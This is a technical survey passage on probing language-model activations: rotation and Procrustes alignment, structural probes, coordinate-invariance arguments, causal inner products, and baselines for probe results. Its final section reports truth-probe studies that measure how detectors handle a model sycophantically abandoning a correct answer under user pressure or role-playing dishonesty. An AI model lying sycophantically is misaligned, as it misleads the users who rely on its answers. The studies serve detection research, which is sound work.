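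Coordinates unrelated to the classes make the problem worse. If 50 of them each vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, they add about 100 to the squared distance between two activations, while the class gap adds 0.04. No rotation changes the total squared distance. Keeping only the one rotated coordinate that separates the classes removes the 100, and multiplying that coordinate by 5 gives the target distance. Rotating the space, dropping coordinates and stretching coordinates are separate freedoms, so a researcher who reports a "rotation probe" should state whether it could also drop or stretch coordinates.

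### Aligning two spaces by rotation

Researchers also use rotations to compare two activation spaces, such as those of two models that have read the same inputs. Given paired activations xᵢ and yᵢ, each set centred on its own average, the orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the rotation Q that minimises the sum of |xᵢ − Qyᵢ|². It has an exact solution in four steps:

1. Expand each term as |xᵢ|² + |yᵢ|² − 2 xᵢ·Qyᵢ. Only the last part depends on Q, so the task is to maximise the sum of xᵢ·Qyᵢ.
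2. Collect the pairs in the matrix M = Σ xᵢyᵢᵀ. The sum to maximise is then the trace of QᵀM, where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.
3. Write M = USVᵀ, its singular value decomposition. The trace becomes the sum of each singular value times the matching diagonal entry of VᵀQᵀU, which is itself a rotation.
4. No entry of a rotation can exceed 1, so the sum is largest when VᵀQᵀU is the identity. This gives Q = UVᵀ.

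The solution keeps the two rotations in M and discards the stretch. For example, without centring, let y₁ = (1, 0) and y₂ = (0, 1) correspond to x₁ = (0, 2) and x₂ = (−1, 0). Then M has rows (0, −1) and (2, 0) and singular values 2 and 1. The best rotation is a quarter turn anticlockwise, which sends y₂ exactly to x₂ but y₁ to (0, 1), one unit short of x₁. An unconstrained linear map would fit both pairs exactly.

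That leftover error is informative because a rotation is hard to fit by accident. A rotation can match every pair exactly only if each inner product among the x vectors equals the corresponding one among the y vectors. An unconstrained linear map, by contrast, can usually send any set of activations to any other when there are no more examples than dimensions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) cites a related result by Kornblith and colleagues (2019) that no similarity measure unchanged by invertible linear maps can distinguish two typical sets of activations when there are at least as many dimensions as inputs.

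### The structural probe

The best-known probe with a fixed final step is the structural probe, whose matrix B makes distances between activations match the steps between words in a dependency tree. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, used the squared distance. For a sentence of s words, training minimises

(1/s²) Σ | steps(i, j) − |B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|² |, summed over all pairs of words.

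A companion probe makes the squared length |Bhᵢ|² match the word's depth, which is its number of steps from the root of the tree.

The distance has to be squared because plain distances cannot reproduce most trees. If three words all depend on a fourth, each of the three is one step from the fourth and two steps from the others. With plain distances, the fourth word would have to be the midpoint of every pair, which is impossible for three different points. Squared distances can reproduce any tree if each link gets its own perpendicular direction. In "the dog barked", for example, "barked" can be placed at (0, 0), "dog" at (1, 0) and "the" at (1, 1). The squared distance from "the" to "barked" is then 2 and the other two squared distances are 1, as in the tree. The squared lengths of the three vectors, 0, 1 and 2, are the words' depths.

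Hewitt and Manning found such matrices for ELMo and BERT but not for their baselines. The distance between two words is the same in both directions, so it does not show which of two linked words depends on the other. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) starts from a related limitation: these distances were designed to show whether two words are linked, but not the type or direction of the link. The concern that the probe may rely on surface cues, such as how far apart two words are in the sentence, motivates the tests in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025).

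### Splitting the probe into a rotation and a scaling vector

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, separated the turning in B from the stretching. Write B = UDVᵀ, where U and V are rotations and D is diagonal, and let Δ = hᵢ − hⱼ. Then

|BΔ|² = ΔᵀVDUᵀUDVᵀΔ = |DVᵀΔ|²,

because UᵀU = I. The last rotation cancels, since turning the output doesn't change any distance. What remains is one rotation Vᵀ followed by a scaling vector d, which holds one multiplier for each rotated coordinate.

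The two forms agree for the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (−2, −1), whose singular values are 3 and 1. The matrix maps Δ = (1, 0) to (1, −2), which has squared length 5. In the rotated coordinates, Δ is (0.71, 0.71) up to sign. Scaling by the singular values gives (2.12, 0.71), whose squared length is 4.5 + 0.5 = 5.

Limisiewicz and Mareček trained both forms on BERT-large, which has 24 layers and 1,024 dimensions. They probed for depth and distance in four structures:

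- the dependency tree;
- WordNet's hypernymy tree, in which "dog" sits below "animal";
- the order of the words in the sentence;
- randomly generated trees, as a control.

The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and true values at the best layer. For random trees, this is the correlation on the training data, so a high value means that the probe memorised that data. The last column counts the scaling entries that did not shrink to almost zero.

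| Task | Structural probe | Rotation and scaling | Scaling only | Dimensions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency depth | 0.856 | 0.858 | 0.459 | 137 |
| Dependency distance | 0.843 | 0.842 | 0.513 | 189 |
| Hypernymy depth | 0.892 | 0.882 | 0.572 | 19 |
| Hypernymy distance | 0.816 | 0.803 | 0.560 | 263 |
| Random-tree depth | 0.206 | 0.136 | 0.008 | 259 |
| Random-tree distance | 0.242 | 0.220 | 0.149 | 399 |
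| Selectivity | 0.673 | 0.713 | 0.385 | |

Selectivity here is the average correlation on the real structures, including word order, minus the average on random trees. Both probes recover word order almost perfectly, and the rotated probe needs 20 dimensions for depth and 98 for distance. Scaling BERT's coordinates without rotating them works much worse, which fits the view that individual coordinates of a transformer's main activations have no special status.

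The two probes can produce exactly the same distances. The structural probe's distances depend on B only through the symmetric matrix BᵀB, which has 1,024 × 1,025/2 = 524,800 free parameters. A rotation has 1,024 × 1,023/2 = 523,776 free parameters and the scaling vector adds 1,024, for the same total. The random-tree score must therefore have dropped because training ended at a different solution, not because the constraint removed capacity.

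Limisiewicz and Mareček note that their probe's loss is not convex, unlike the structural probe's. The structural probe's loss is convex in BᵀB, but training adjusts B itself, and the loss is not convex in B. For example, with one dimension and one pair of words one step apart, the loss is |1 − b²|, which has separate minima at 1 and −1. The solution that either probe reaches can therefore depend on how training went. The rise in selectivity from 0.673 to 0.713 is thus a difference between two training procedures, and a different learning rate or penalty might produce a similar gain in the structural probe.

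The rotation is also only approximate. Limisiewicz and Mareček add a penalty to the loss,

0.05 × (‖VᵀV − I‖² + ‖VVᵀ − I‖²),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. For a square matrix the two terms are always equal, so this is a single penalty with twice the weight. They report that it settled early in training and that weights ten times larger or smaller gave the same results. In the runs with a sparsity penalty, they switched that penalty on once the bracket had fallen below 1.5. At that level the singular values of V differ from 1 by about 1.4% on average, if the deviation is spread evenly.

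### What shared coordinates and readable scales add

Splitting the probe into a rotation and a scaling vector becomes a real restriction when several tasks share the rotation and each has its own scaling vector. For all eight tasks, Limisiewicz and Mareček's formula gives 1,024 × 1,023/2 + 8 × 1,024 = 531,968 degrees of freedom, compared with about 4.2 million for eight separate structural probes. They print 523,766, which looks like a misprint of the first term alone (523,776). With the shared rotation, the average correlation on the real structures fell only from 0.891 to 0.883, and selectivity rose to 0.726.

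Sharing the rotation also makes coordinates comparable across tasks, since coordinate 12 is the same direction for syntax as for hypernymy. After joint training on layer 16, the probe kept 126 dimensions for dependency distance and 131 for hypernymy distance, with no overlap. Two random sets of that size would share about 16. The depth tasks showed the same separation, but dependency distance and word-order distance shared 23 dimensions. Limisiewicz and Mareček suggest that this overlap arises because dependency links can often be guessed from word positions, the same surface cue that worries critics of the structural probe.

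The separation is weaker at the first layer and almost vanishes at the last. The separation shows that perpendicular subspaces are enough to predict the two structures, but not that BERT has one subspace for each. Many subspaces may predict a structure about equally well, and a shared rotation favors perpendicular ones.

The scaling vector also makes it easy to shrink the probe. With a strong sparsity penalty, one direction predicted dependency depth with a correlation of 0.822, against 0.858 for the full probe. Predicting hypernymy distance still took 52 directions, and the correlation dropped to 0.737. The prediction from one direction is the square of a single coordinate, so it ignores the coordinate's sign.

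Limisiewicz and Mareček use the size of each scaling entry to measure how relevant that dimension is. Like ranking dimensions by a probe's weights, this ignores how much each dimension varies. Multiplying each entry by its dimension's standard deviation gives a fairer ranking.

### The objection that angles are arbitrary

The discussion so far has assumed that lengths and angles in activation space are facts about the network. A theorem in Lee and Kondor's *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) casts doubt on this. Suppose two models of the same width give every possible next token the same score on every input. Let h and h* be their final activations and U and U* their unembedding matrices, so that U*h* = Uh. If the columns of U* are linearly independent, U* has a left inverse L, and multiplying both sides by L gives h* = LUh. So h* is a linear function of h, and the same argument in the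 other direction makes h a linear function of h*. If the activations span the space, the two models' activations are therefore related by an invertible linear map. Biases in the final layer also allow a shift, which makes the map affine.

Affine maps can change angles. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) leaves (1, 0) unchanged and sends (0, 1) to (1, 1), turning a right angle into 45°. If a developer applied this shear to a model's final activations and changed the unembedding to compensate, the model's outputs would stay the same, but concepts represented along (1, 0) and (0, 1) would now be at 45° instead of perpendicular.

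Lee and Kondor conclude that a probe family should be stable, meaning that it can still produce the same scores after any affine change of coordinates. They also want it to be shallow, which they define as consisting of all weighted sums of a fixed, finite list of functions. They prove that the only stable and shallow families of continuous functions, apart from the one containing only the zero function, are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes with a bias are the case where that degree is 1.

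Some probe families fail because transforming the activations can require a probe outside the family. For example, shifting the activations can move the kink in the ReLU function, max(0, x), to any other point, and no finite list of functions can reproduce all of these kinks. Probes restricted to a few neurons also fail, because a direction that lies along one neuron before the transformation generally doesn't afterwards.

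If B is unrestricted, the structural probe can give the same distances after any invertible affine map of the representations. A shift cancels in hᵢ − hⱼ, and replacing B with BA⁻¹ undoes any invertible matrix A. But the rotation and scales that make up B are not preserved. For example, if a two-dimensional probe has scales 1 and 1, then after a unit shear of the representations, the probe that gives the same distances has scales 1.62 and 0.62.

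An affine map also preserves little of the separation between syntax and hypernymy. The two subspaces still meet only at the origin, but so do two random subspaces of 126 and 131 dimensions in a 1,024-dimensional space. The surprising part of the finding was that the subspaces were perpendicular, which depends on the ordinary inner product.

Yao and colleagues sort common measurements by the changes of coordinates they survive. The table is a short version.

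| Allowed change of coordinates | Still meaningful | No longer meaningful |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation and shift | Distances, angles between directions | Values of single coordinates |
| Rotation, shift and one overall scale | Angles, ratios of distances | Distances |
| Any invertible linear map and shift | Dimension of a subspace, whether a linear probe can read a property | Angles, ratios of distances |

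They also point out that the penalty in an ordinary ridge or logistic probe already makes its predictions depend on lengths in the representation space. A linear probe without a penalty gives the same predictions after any invertible linear change to the representation, but when a penalty is added, the predictions stay exactly the same only after rotations and shifts.

### Polynomial probes and transfer between models

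Lee and Kondor compared linear probes with quadratic ones. When the label was whether two hidden yes-or-no features were equal, the linear probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.501 and the quadratic probe 1.000. The colour of an Othello disc is a label of the same form, so a linear probe can't read it from ownership and turn.

For language, they tested subject–verb agreement in three small Pythia models. They trained 30 linear probes on single words, then fitted a second classifier to the 60 scores for a subject and a verb. A linear classifier got an AUROC of 0.733 on the smallest model and 0.755 on the largest. Adding one product of two linear scores raised this to 0.901 and 0.955. A full quadratic, with a weight for every pair of scores, did worse than the single product because it overfitted.

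These results reflect the probe's power. Lee and Kondor paired each subject with a verb from a different sentence so that the classifier couldn't recognise sentences. The model never processed the two words together, so it can't have computed whether they agree. The probe's degree-2 term computed agreement from grammatical number information that a linear probe could already read.

The theorem also suggests a way to transfer a detector from one model to another. A bank of 11 linear probes depends on at most 11 directions, so the two models' activations need to correspond only along those directions. Lee and Kondor ran the same unlabelled inputs through both models, fitted a ridge regression between the activations within the subspace these directions span, and applied the original probes. The table gives AUROCs for probes trained on Qwen-2.5-7B.

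| Property | Original model | Moved to Qwen-2.5-14B | Moved to Mistral-7B | Moved to an untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.955 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.926 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.781 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.857 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

Most detectors transferred well without any labels from the new model, though the jailbreak detector was much less useful on Mistral. The experiments support the idea that a linear map connects what probes read in different models. They don't test whether a rotation would have been enough, because ridge regression can fit maps that also stretch the activations.

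Lee and Kondor also tried to transfer probes for properties outside the bank. For privacy violations, the small space gave 0.677 on Mistral, while a linear map between the full activations gave 0.929. They favour the small space because its poor score indicates that no probe in the bank covers the property. But the full map produced a working detector, so it is the better choice for someone who needs only that. The small space makes more sense when there are no labels to check the result and it would be harmful to assume wrongly that the bank covers the property.

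### What normalisation does to the objection

The theorem assumes the final activation can take any value. In most current language models it can't, because RMS normalisation rescales the residual stream before each attention and feed-forward block and again before the unembedding. It divides an activation h by its root mean square, r(h) = |h|/√d, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The derivation below uses only this definition.

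Let M be the matrix that reads the normalised activation, with the gains included, so the next component receives Mh/r(h).

- If a rotation Q turns every activation, r(Qh) = r(h), because the length hasn't changed. Replacing M with MQᵀ gives MQᵀQh/r(h) = Mh/r(h), exactly as before.
- If every activation is multiplied by the same positive number, the division cancels it.
- If a matrix A stretches the space unevenly, replacing M with MA⁻¹ gives Mh/r(Ah), which is the old value times |h|/|Ah|. For a threefold stretch of the first axis, this factor is 0.33 for h = (1, 0), 0.45 for (1, 1) and 1 for (0, 1). No fixed matrix can correct a factor that changes with the input.

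The rotation of the residual stream that Elhage and colleagues described leaves every output unchanged even with normalisation included, but a shear does not.

The same reasoning narrows Lee and Kondor's theorem. Suppose two models have the same width and identical scores, and both end in RMS normalisation and an unembedding without a bias. If the gains are counted as part of the unembedding, the theorem gives x* = Ax for some matrix A, where x and x* are the two models' normalised activations before the gains. Both vectors have squared length d, so xᵀAᵀAx = xᵀx for every activation. This implies AᵀA = I, making A a rotation, provided that no nonzero quadratic form is zero on all the activations. At width 4,096, meeting this condition takes at least 8.4 million different activations, which a model produces after reading a few thousand long documents.

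So for these models the ordinary inner product at the residual stream is not just an artifact of the chosen coordinates. The argument is weaker for models such as BERT, which use the older layer normalisation that also subtracts the average of the coordinates. This subtraction singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so only rotations that fix that direction are harmless.

The argument for restricting probes to norm-preserving maps fails inside the attention mechanism. Attention compares a query vector from one position with a key vector from another through their inner product. Yao and colleagues note that multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix Λ, and all keys by the inverse of its transpose, leaves every such product unchanged. In ordinary attention, the cosine between two keys can therefore differ between two versions of a model that compute the same function. KeyDiff, a method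 for saving memory in long conversations, discards stored tokens whose keys have a high cosine with others, so it could discard different tokens in the two versions. Rotary position encoding, which many current models use, restricts the choice of Λ but still allows some of these changes.

Lee and Kondor acknowledge that middle layers may have symmetries other than the affine ones, and RMS normalisation is one reason to expect this. It shows that a rotation-only claim about the residual stream can be well defined, but not that the angle between two concepts is meaningful.

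### The causal inner product and the angle between two concepts

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, looked for an inner product under which angles are meaningful. They model the last step of a language model as a softmax over λ(x)·γ(y), where λ(x) is the final activation for context x and γ(y) is the unembedding vector of word y. Replacing γ with Aγ + β and λ with the inverse transpose of A times λ leaves every probability unchanged, so the training objective doesn't determine an inner product.

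They therefore require causally separable concepts to be perpendicular, and call an inner product that satisfies this for all such concepts a causal inner product. Two concepts are causally separable if a word can vary in one without varying in the other. Male/female and English/French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English/French and English/Russian are not, since a word can't be both French and Russian.

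To estimate it, Park and colleagues assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its values on separable concepts are uncorrelated. This leads them to

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. The principle does not determine the formula completely. Perpendicularity imposes d(d − 1)/2 conditions on a matrix with d(d + 1)/2 free entries, which leaves d free choices, and Park and colleagues make the simplest one.

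The formula relates the probe that reads a concept to the steering vector that changes it. Let γ̄ be the average difference between the unembedding vectors of paired words such as "king" and "queen". Then γ̄ serves as a probe for the concept, and adding Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄ to the activation changes the concept. The probe and the steering vector differ in ordinary coordinates but are the same after whitening, a linear change of coordinates that makes the unembedding vectors vary equally in every direction.

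Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts on LLaMA-2 7B. For every concept except thing/part, the vector differences between paired words pointed in a shared direction. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under their new inner product, but related concepts, such as the ten about verb forms, were not. Adding the male/female steering vector to the activation for "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word but hardly changed the odds of "King" against "king".

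The steering results are stronger evidence than the right angles, because random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* against a later paper, in which Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the framework to categories such as "is an animal". Golechha and colleagues found that made-up categories of random words form the same geometric shapes as real ones, and that whitening gives even an untrained, random unembedding the same geometry. The pairs that are not perpendicular are the informative part of the original result, because random vectors don't form blocks of related concepts.

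If the causal inner product captures how models organise meaning, it should help align concepts across languages. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested this with 17 models and four language pairs. They whitened the activations of each language, fitted a Procrustes rotation between them, and checked whether a concept vector carried over from one language pointed the same way as the vector found in the other. Whitening before the rotation beat a plain Procrustes rotation in 50.3% of comparisons. A version with the same amounts of stretching along randomly chosen axes did so in 51.0%, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.95), so the particular axes in Cov(γ) gave no measurable advantage.

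One result in the study does fit the theory. In the final layer, concept vectors computed as differences of means lay mostly along directions in which the unembedding vectors vary little, while differences between unembedding vectors lay mostly along directions in which the unembedding vectors vary a lot. The formula Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄ roughly predicts this, since the inverse covariance shrinks a vector along the high-variance directions and enlarges it along the others. The evidence therefore favours the relation between probes and steering vectors over the more ambitious idea of a geometry shared across languages. Both claims concern only the final layer.

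Yao and colleagues explain why the cosine between a probe and a steering vector is especially fragile. When a matrix A changes the coordinates, a steering vector v becomes Av, but a probe's weights w must be multiplied by the inverse transpose of A to keep giving the same scores. For example, if v and w both equal (0, 1), their cosine is 1, but the shear that sends (x, y) to (x + y, y) changes v to (1, 1) and leaves w at (0, 1), which lowers the cosine to 0.71. Rotations change both vectors in the same way, so the comparison is valid only if the allowed coordinate changes are limited to rotations, perhaps with one overall scale.

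An angle is specific to one set of trained weights. Two training runs of the same architecture can reach similar behaviour with different geometry, and the normalisation argument doesn't rule this out, because it assumes identical outputs. Yao and colleagues ask researchers who generalise an angle beyond the model they measured to show that it stays the same across random seeds and training runs. A cosine near zero also has to differ from the cosine between random directions that went through the same whitening.

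## Checking the probe against baselines, confounds and new data

A probe can score well on a property the network never learned, because the wording of the input may reveal the label or the architecture alone may make the property readable. Researchers check for this by comparing the probe with simpler systems on the same task and by testing it on data unlike its training data.

### Baselines

The simplest baseline always predicts the most common label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* labels activations from a model's written-out reasoning, and only 17% of those from LLaMA 3.1 8B are positive. Always answering "negative" would be 83% accurate, so the study reports AUROC, on which this baseline scores 0.5. For labels on words, a stronger baseline gives each word the tag it has most often in the training data. This baseline reached 89.9% on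 the part-of-speech data used in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018).

The next baseline is a classifier or regression fitted directly on the input text. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, built such baselines for several well-known probe studies. For Gurnee and Tegmark's places and dates, the baseline saw only how often each sequence of two to four characters occurs in a name. Garg then computed how much of the remaining distance to the best possible score the probe covers:

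share = (probe score − baseline score) / (best possible score − baseline score).

Nobody knows the best possible score for these datasets, so Garg sets it to 1. This makes the share too low, and a baseline weaker than it could be makes it too high, so the figures are approximate.

| Dataset | Baseline R² | 70B probe R² | Share, 7B model | Share, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places, world | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
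| Places, US | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Places, New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Releases of songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

The spelling of a place's name predicts its location surprisingly well, partly because some names include a state. The probes still do much better than this spelling baseline on the world map, but not measurably better in New York City, where names often contain a borough or a street number. The 70B probe's score there is 0.36, within the baseline's 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.37.

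On Othello, Garg's strongest baseline uses who placed each disc and when, but ignores flips. It predicts whether a square is black, white or empty with 80% accuracy, compared with 74% for a linear probe on the network. When the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", the baseline gets 81% and the probe gets 99%. The extra 18 points must come from information about flips, so the gap is better evidence that the network tracks the board than the 99% alone.

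The result depends on the choice of baseline. The black/white probe covers 33% of the remaining distance, instead of −30%, when compared with a weaker baseline that uses only the square and the move number. Garg recommends choosing the baselines before seeing the probe's score and reporting several, from weak to strong.

A strong baseline can also leave a probe's result inconclusive. Chen and colleagues (2024) probed Llama-2-Chat for users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status and reached 94–98% accuracy. Garg's baseline of word and character counts reached 92–98% on the same conversations, in which GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat had played users in a way meant to reveal those attributes. Llama-2-Chat may still represent its users' attributes, but this dataset can't show that it does.

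A probe on the embedding layer provides a baseline for probes on later layers. An embedding is the vector that a network looks up for a token before any layer has run, so in the networks that Zhang and Bowman studied, it depends only on the word. A probe on it gives every occurrence of a word the same tag, and can do no better than choosing that word's most frequent tag. With all the training data, these probes scored about 90%, whether the embeddings were trained or random. A probe on a later layer has to score higher than that before a researcher can conclude that the network uses context.

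### Why untrained networks score well

An untrained copy of the network, with random weights, is often the most demanding baseline. Zhang and Bowman probed LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence word by word and carry a running summary. The probes predicted each word's part of speech and its supertag, one of 1,327 detailed labels for grammatical role. They were nonlinear, with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. The table gives accuracy for the first layer of an untrained network and the better layer of a language model trained on 63 million sentences.

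| Task | Probe training data | Most frequent tag per word | Untrained | Trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.9 | 3.2 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.1 | 5.6 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 | 20.3 |
| Supertags | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 | 7.7 |
| Supertags | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 13.1 |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 | 23.0 |

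Random weights mix the input without discarding it. In "the dog barked", the untrained network's activation at "dog" is a random mixture of the vectors for "dog" and its neighbours. With enough labelled sentences, a probe can learn which mixtures go with which tags, in effect memorising short sequences of words. To test this explanation, Zhang and Bowman trained probes to identify a nearby word from about 1,000 candidates. Probes on the untrained networks did better than probes on any trained network. When the tagging probe was trained on only 1% of the labelled sentences, it had too few sequences to memorise, and its score on the untrained network fell below the word-by-word baseline.

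A probe scored 93.7% on an untrained network, so a high score alone isn't good evidence that a network has learned grammar. Only the difference between the trained and untrained networks' scores can reflect training. That difference grows from 3 to 20 points as the probe's training data shrinks, so researchers should compare the two networks using several sizes of probe training set.

Comparisons between layers also need an untrained baseline. Earlier researchers had found that the first layer of a translation model encodes part of speech better than the second. Zhang and Bowman found the same pattern in untrained networks (93.7% accuracy against 90.5%), so it may come from the architecture. Training can also make a property harder to read. Networks trained to copy their input scored below untrained ones when the probes had all the labelled data.

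### Matching the control to the confound

Random control labels have to follow the suspected shortcut, which in the chain-of-thought study was an activation's position in the reasoning. The researchers took the activation at each token of a model's reasoning and inserted it into a second run, where the prompt told the model to answer immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" otherwise. For each of 25 reasoning tasks, they trained a linear probe to predict this label. Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could predict the label well from position alone.

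The researchers used two controls for this:

- The fixed-label control gives all activations at the same position one random label, which a probe can learn only by reading the position.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but the label no longer depends on anything else.

| Model | Probe AUROC | Fixed-label control | Within-position control | Selectivity, fixed-label | Selectivity, within-position |
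|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 | 0.197 | 0.263 |

The within-position control better estimates how much position contributes to the real score. A probe that reads position perfectly could get an AUROC of 1 on fixed labels, but on labels shuffled within each position it can only learn that some positions succeed more often than others. This raised AUROC only 0.03 to 0.05 above chance, so position explains little of the result.

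Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 probes, though only 0.042 for one. Neither control would detect a probe that picks up on how easy the question is, because both remove the link between the label and the question. Shuffling the labels among the activations of a single question would test for that.

Sometimes the texts with one label differ in many ways from the texts with the other. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) studied whether a probe can detect benchmark contamination, meaning that test questions were in a model's training data. The probe has to separate suspect items from reference items that the model has probably never seen. If the two sets differ in topic or style, it can do so without detecting any memory of the items.

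Braun therefore compares the probe with a strong classifier built on surface features. The classifier combines averaged token embeddings, character sequences, simple statistics such as length and the share of digits, and the probability that an unrelated language model gives the text. On WikiMIA, a common test set whose two halves come from different periods, it reached a balanced accuracy of about 0.86 without using the model under test. On training and validation text from the Pile, a large public training corpus, it scored 0.49 to 0.52, which is about chance. A high probe score on WikiMIA is therefore not evidence of memorisation.

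Subtracting the surface score from the probe's score is not a reliable test either, because the surface score depends on how the researcher built the classifier. Braun simulated data with no memorisation and gave the surface classifier 96, 400 or 1,200 features. Its accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570 as the number of features grew, because a classifier with more weights is harder to fit on the same examples. A test based on the probe's largest advantage over this classifier at any layer gave false positives in 3%, 53% and 99% of runs, respectively.

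Braun controls for surface differences by comparing layers with each other. The surface score is the same for every layer, so it cancels out of any comparison between early and late layers. Surface differences can also become easier or harder to read with depth. To correct for this, Braun splits the reference items into two halves that differ in style, measures how the readability of that difference changes with depth, and subtracts the change.

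Another safeguard is to read the activation before the answer appears, as Braun does. An activation read after the answer reflects how plausible the answer is to the model, so the probe could separate the two sets by how well the model performs on them.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a probe predicts a balanced yes-or-no label with 0.90 accuracy on 500 held-out texts. A classifier on word counts gets 0.86, and the probe refitted on randomly shuffled labels gets 0.50.

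| Comparison | Gap | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe and shuffled labels | 0.40 | Whether the score comes from the wording |
| Probe and word counts | 0.04 | Whether a better model of the wording would close the gap |

The score of 0.50 on shuffled labels shows that the procedure doesn't produce high scores when the labels carry no information, as it might if the researcher had chosen the best layer using the test labels. It can't show that the probe detects anything beyond the wording. Word counts alone score 0.86, and the probe scores 0.90, which is 29% of the possible improvement over word counts. Compared only with shuffled labels, the probe would appear to achieve 80% of the possible improvement.

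The 0.04 gap in accuracy also needs a confidence interval. Of the 500 texts, the word-count classifier gets 70 wrong and the probe gets 50 wrong. Suppose the probe is right on 30 texts that the classifier gets wrong, and wrong on 10 that the classifier gets right. The standard error of the gap is then √(40 − 20²/500)/500 = 0.0125, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.015 to 0.065. The gap is probably real but could be very small.

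The 0.04 gap between the probe and the word-count baseline might understate what the activations add. The probe could be reading something unrelated to the wording, and a classifier given both the activations and the word counts might then reach 0.97. Hewitt and colleagues proposed this comparison in 2021 and called it conditional probing. If the combined classifier stays at 0.90, the same as the probe alone, then 0.04 is a fair estimate of what the activations add.

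### Truth probes on new data

A probe can beat its baselines and still rely on a pattern specific to its dataset. Researchers have tested for this mainly with probes that predict whether statements are true. Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models represent truth along a linear direction, and that a probe fitted on one kind of statement works on others. That year, Levinstein and Herrmann argued that existing lie-detection probes did not generalise and were unlikely to measure what a model believes.

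Garg compared the published accuracies for Llama-2 with a baseline that learned only from the wording of the same training statements. Chance is 0.50.

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording only | 13B probe | 70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
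| Cities, plain | Cities, negated | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The probe's success on translations is strong evidence that it learned something more general than wording, because wording learned from number comparisons doesn't help there. Wording can explain the failure on "smaller than" statements. It is enough to classify "larger than" statements with 0.99 accuracy, since a statement that begins with a large number is usually true. The same rule gives the wrong answer every time on "smaller than" statements, and the 13B probe failed in almost the same way. Training on both kinds of statement removes that shortcut.

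Later studies disagree about how far truth probes transfer. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained one probe per task and found that probes generally failed on other tasks. Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, which the study calls near-orthogonal, though a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60°. The ordinary cosine also predicts transfer less well than the Mahalanobis cosine. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on factual statements transferred to multiple-choice and trivia questions on Llama-3.1-8B. Worked examples in the prompt generally helped, even when some of their answers were wrong. The studies probably disagree because their tasks differed in how much they had in common.

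In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues measured both outcomes in one model, Llama-3.3-70B. They tested five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on their own kind and transferred well to the other four, but they scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying:

- In sycophantic lying, the model gives up its original answer to a science question because the user claims expertise and prefers another answer.
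- In expectation-inverted lying, the prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement breaks the user's expectation.

A probe trained on expectation-inverted statements scored 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, well below chance. A single probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all the domains together did well on each. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that probes trained on one domain fail to find it.

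The joint probe's success is only limited evidence for a shared representation, because a probe can combine separate features from each domain. Suppose unit 1 encodes whether factual statements are true and is zero for everything else, and unit 2 does the same for sycophantic answers. A probe with weights (1, 1) classifies both perfectly, though neither unit encodes truth in both domains. This direction is "general" only in that it works on every training domain. A stricter test would leave each domain out of training in turn and score the probe on it. Still, Ying and colleagues are right that a probe's failure to transfer between two domains doesn't rule out a direction that works for both.

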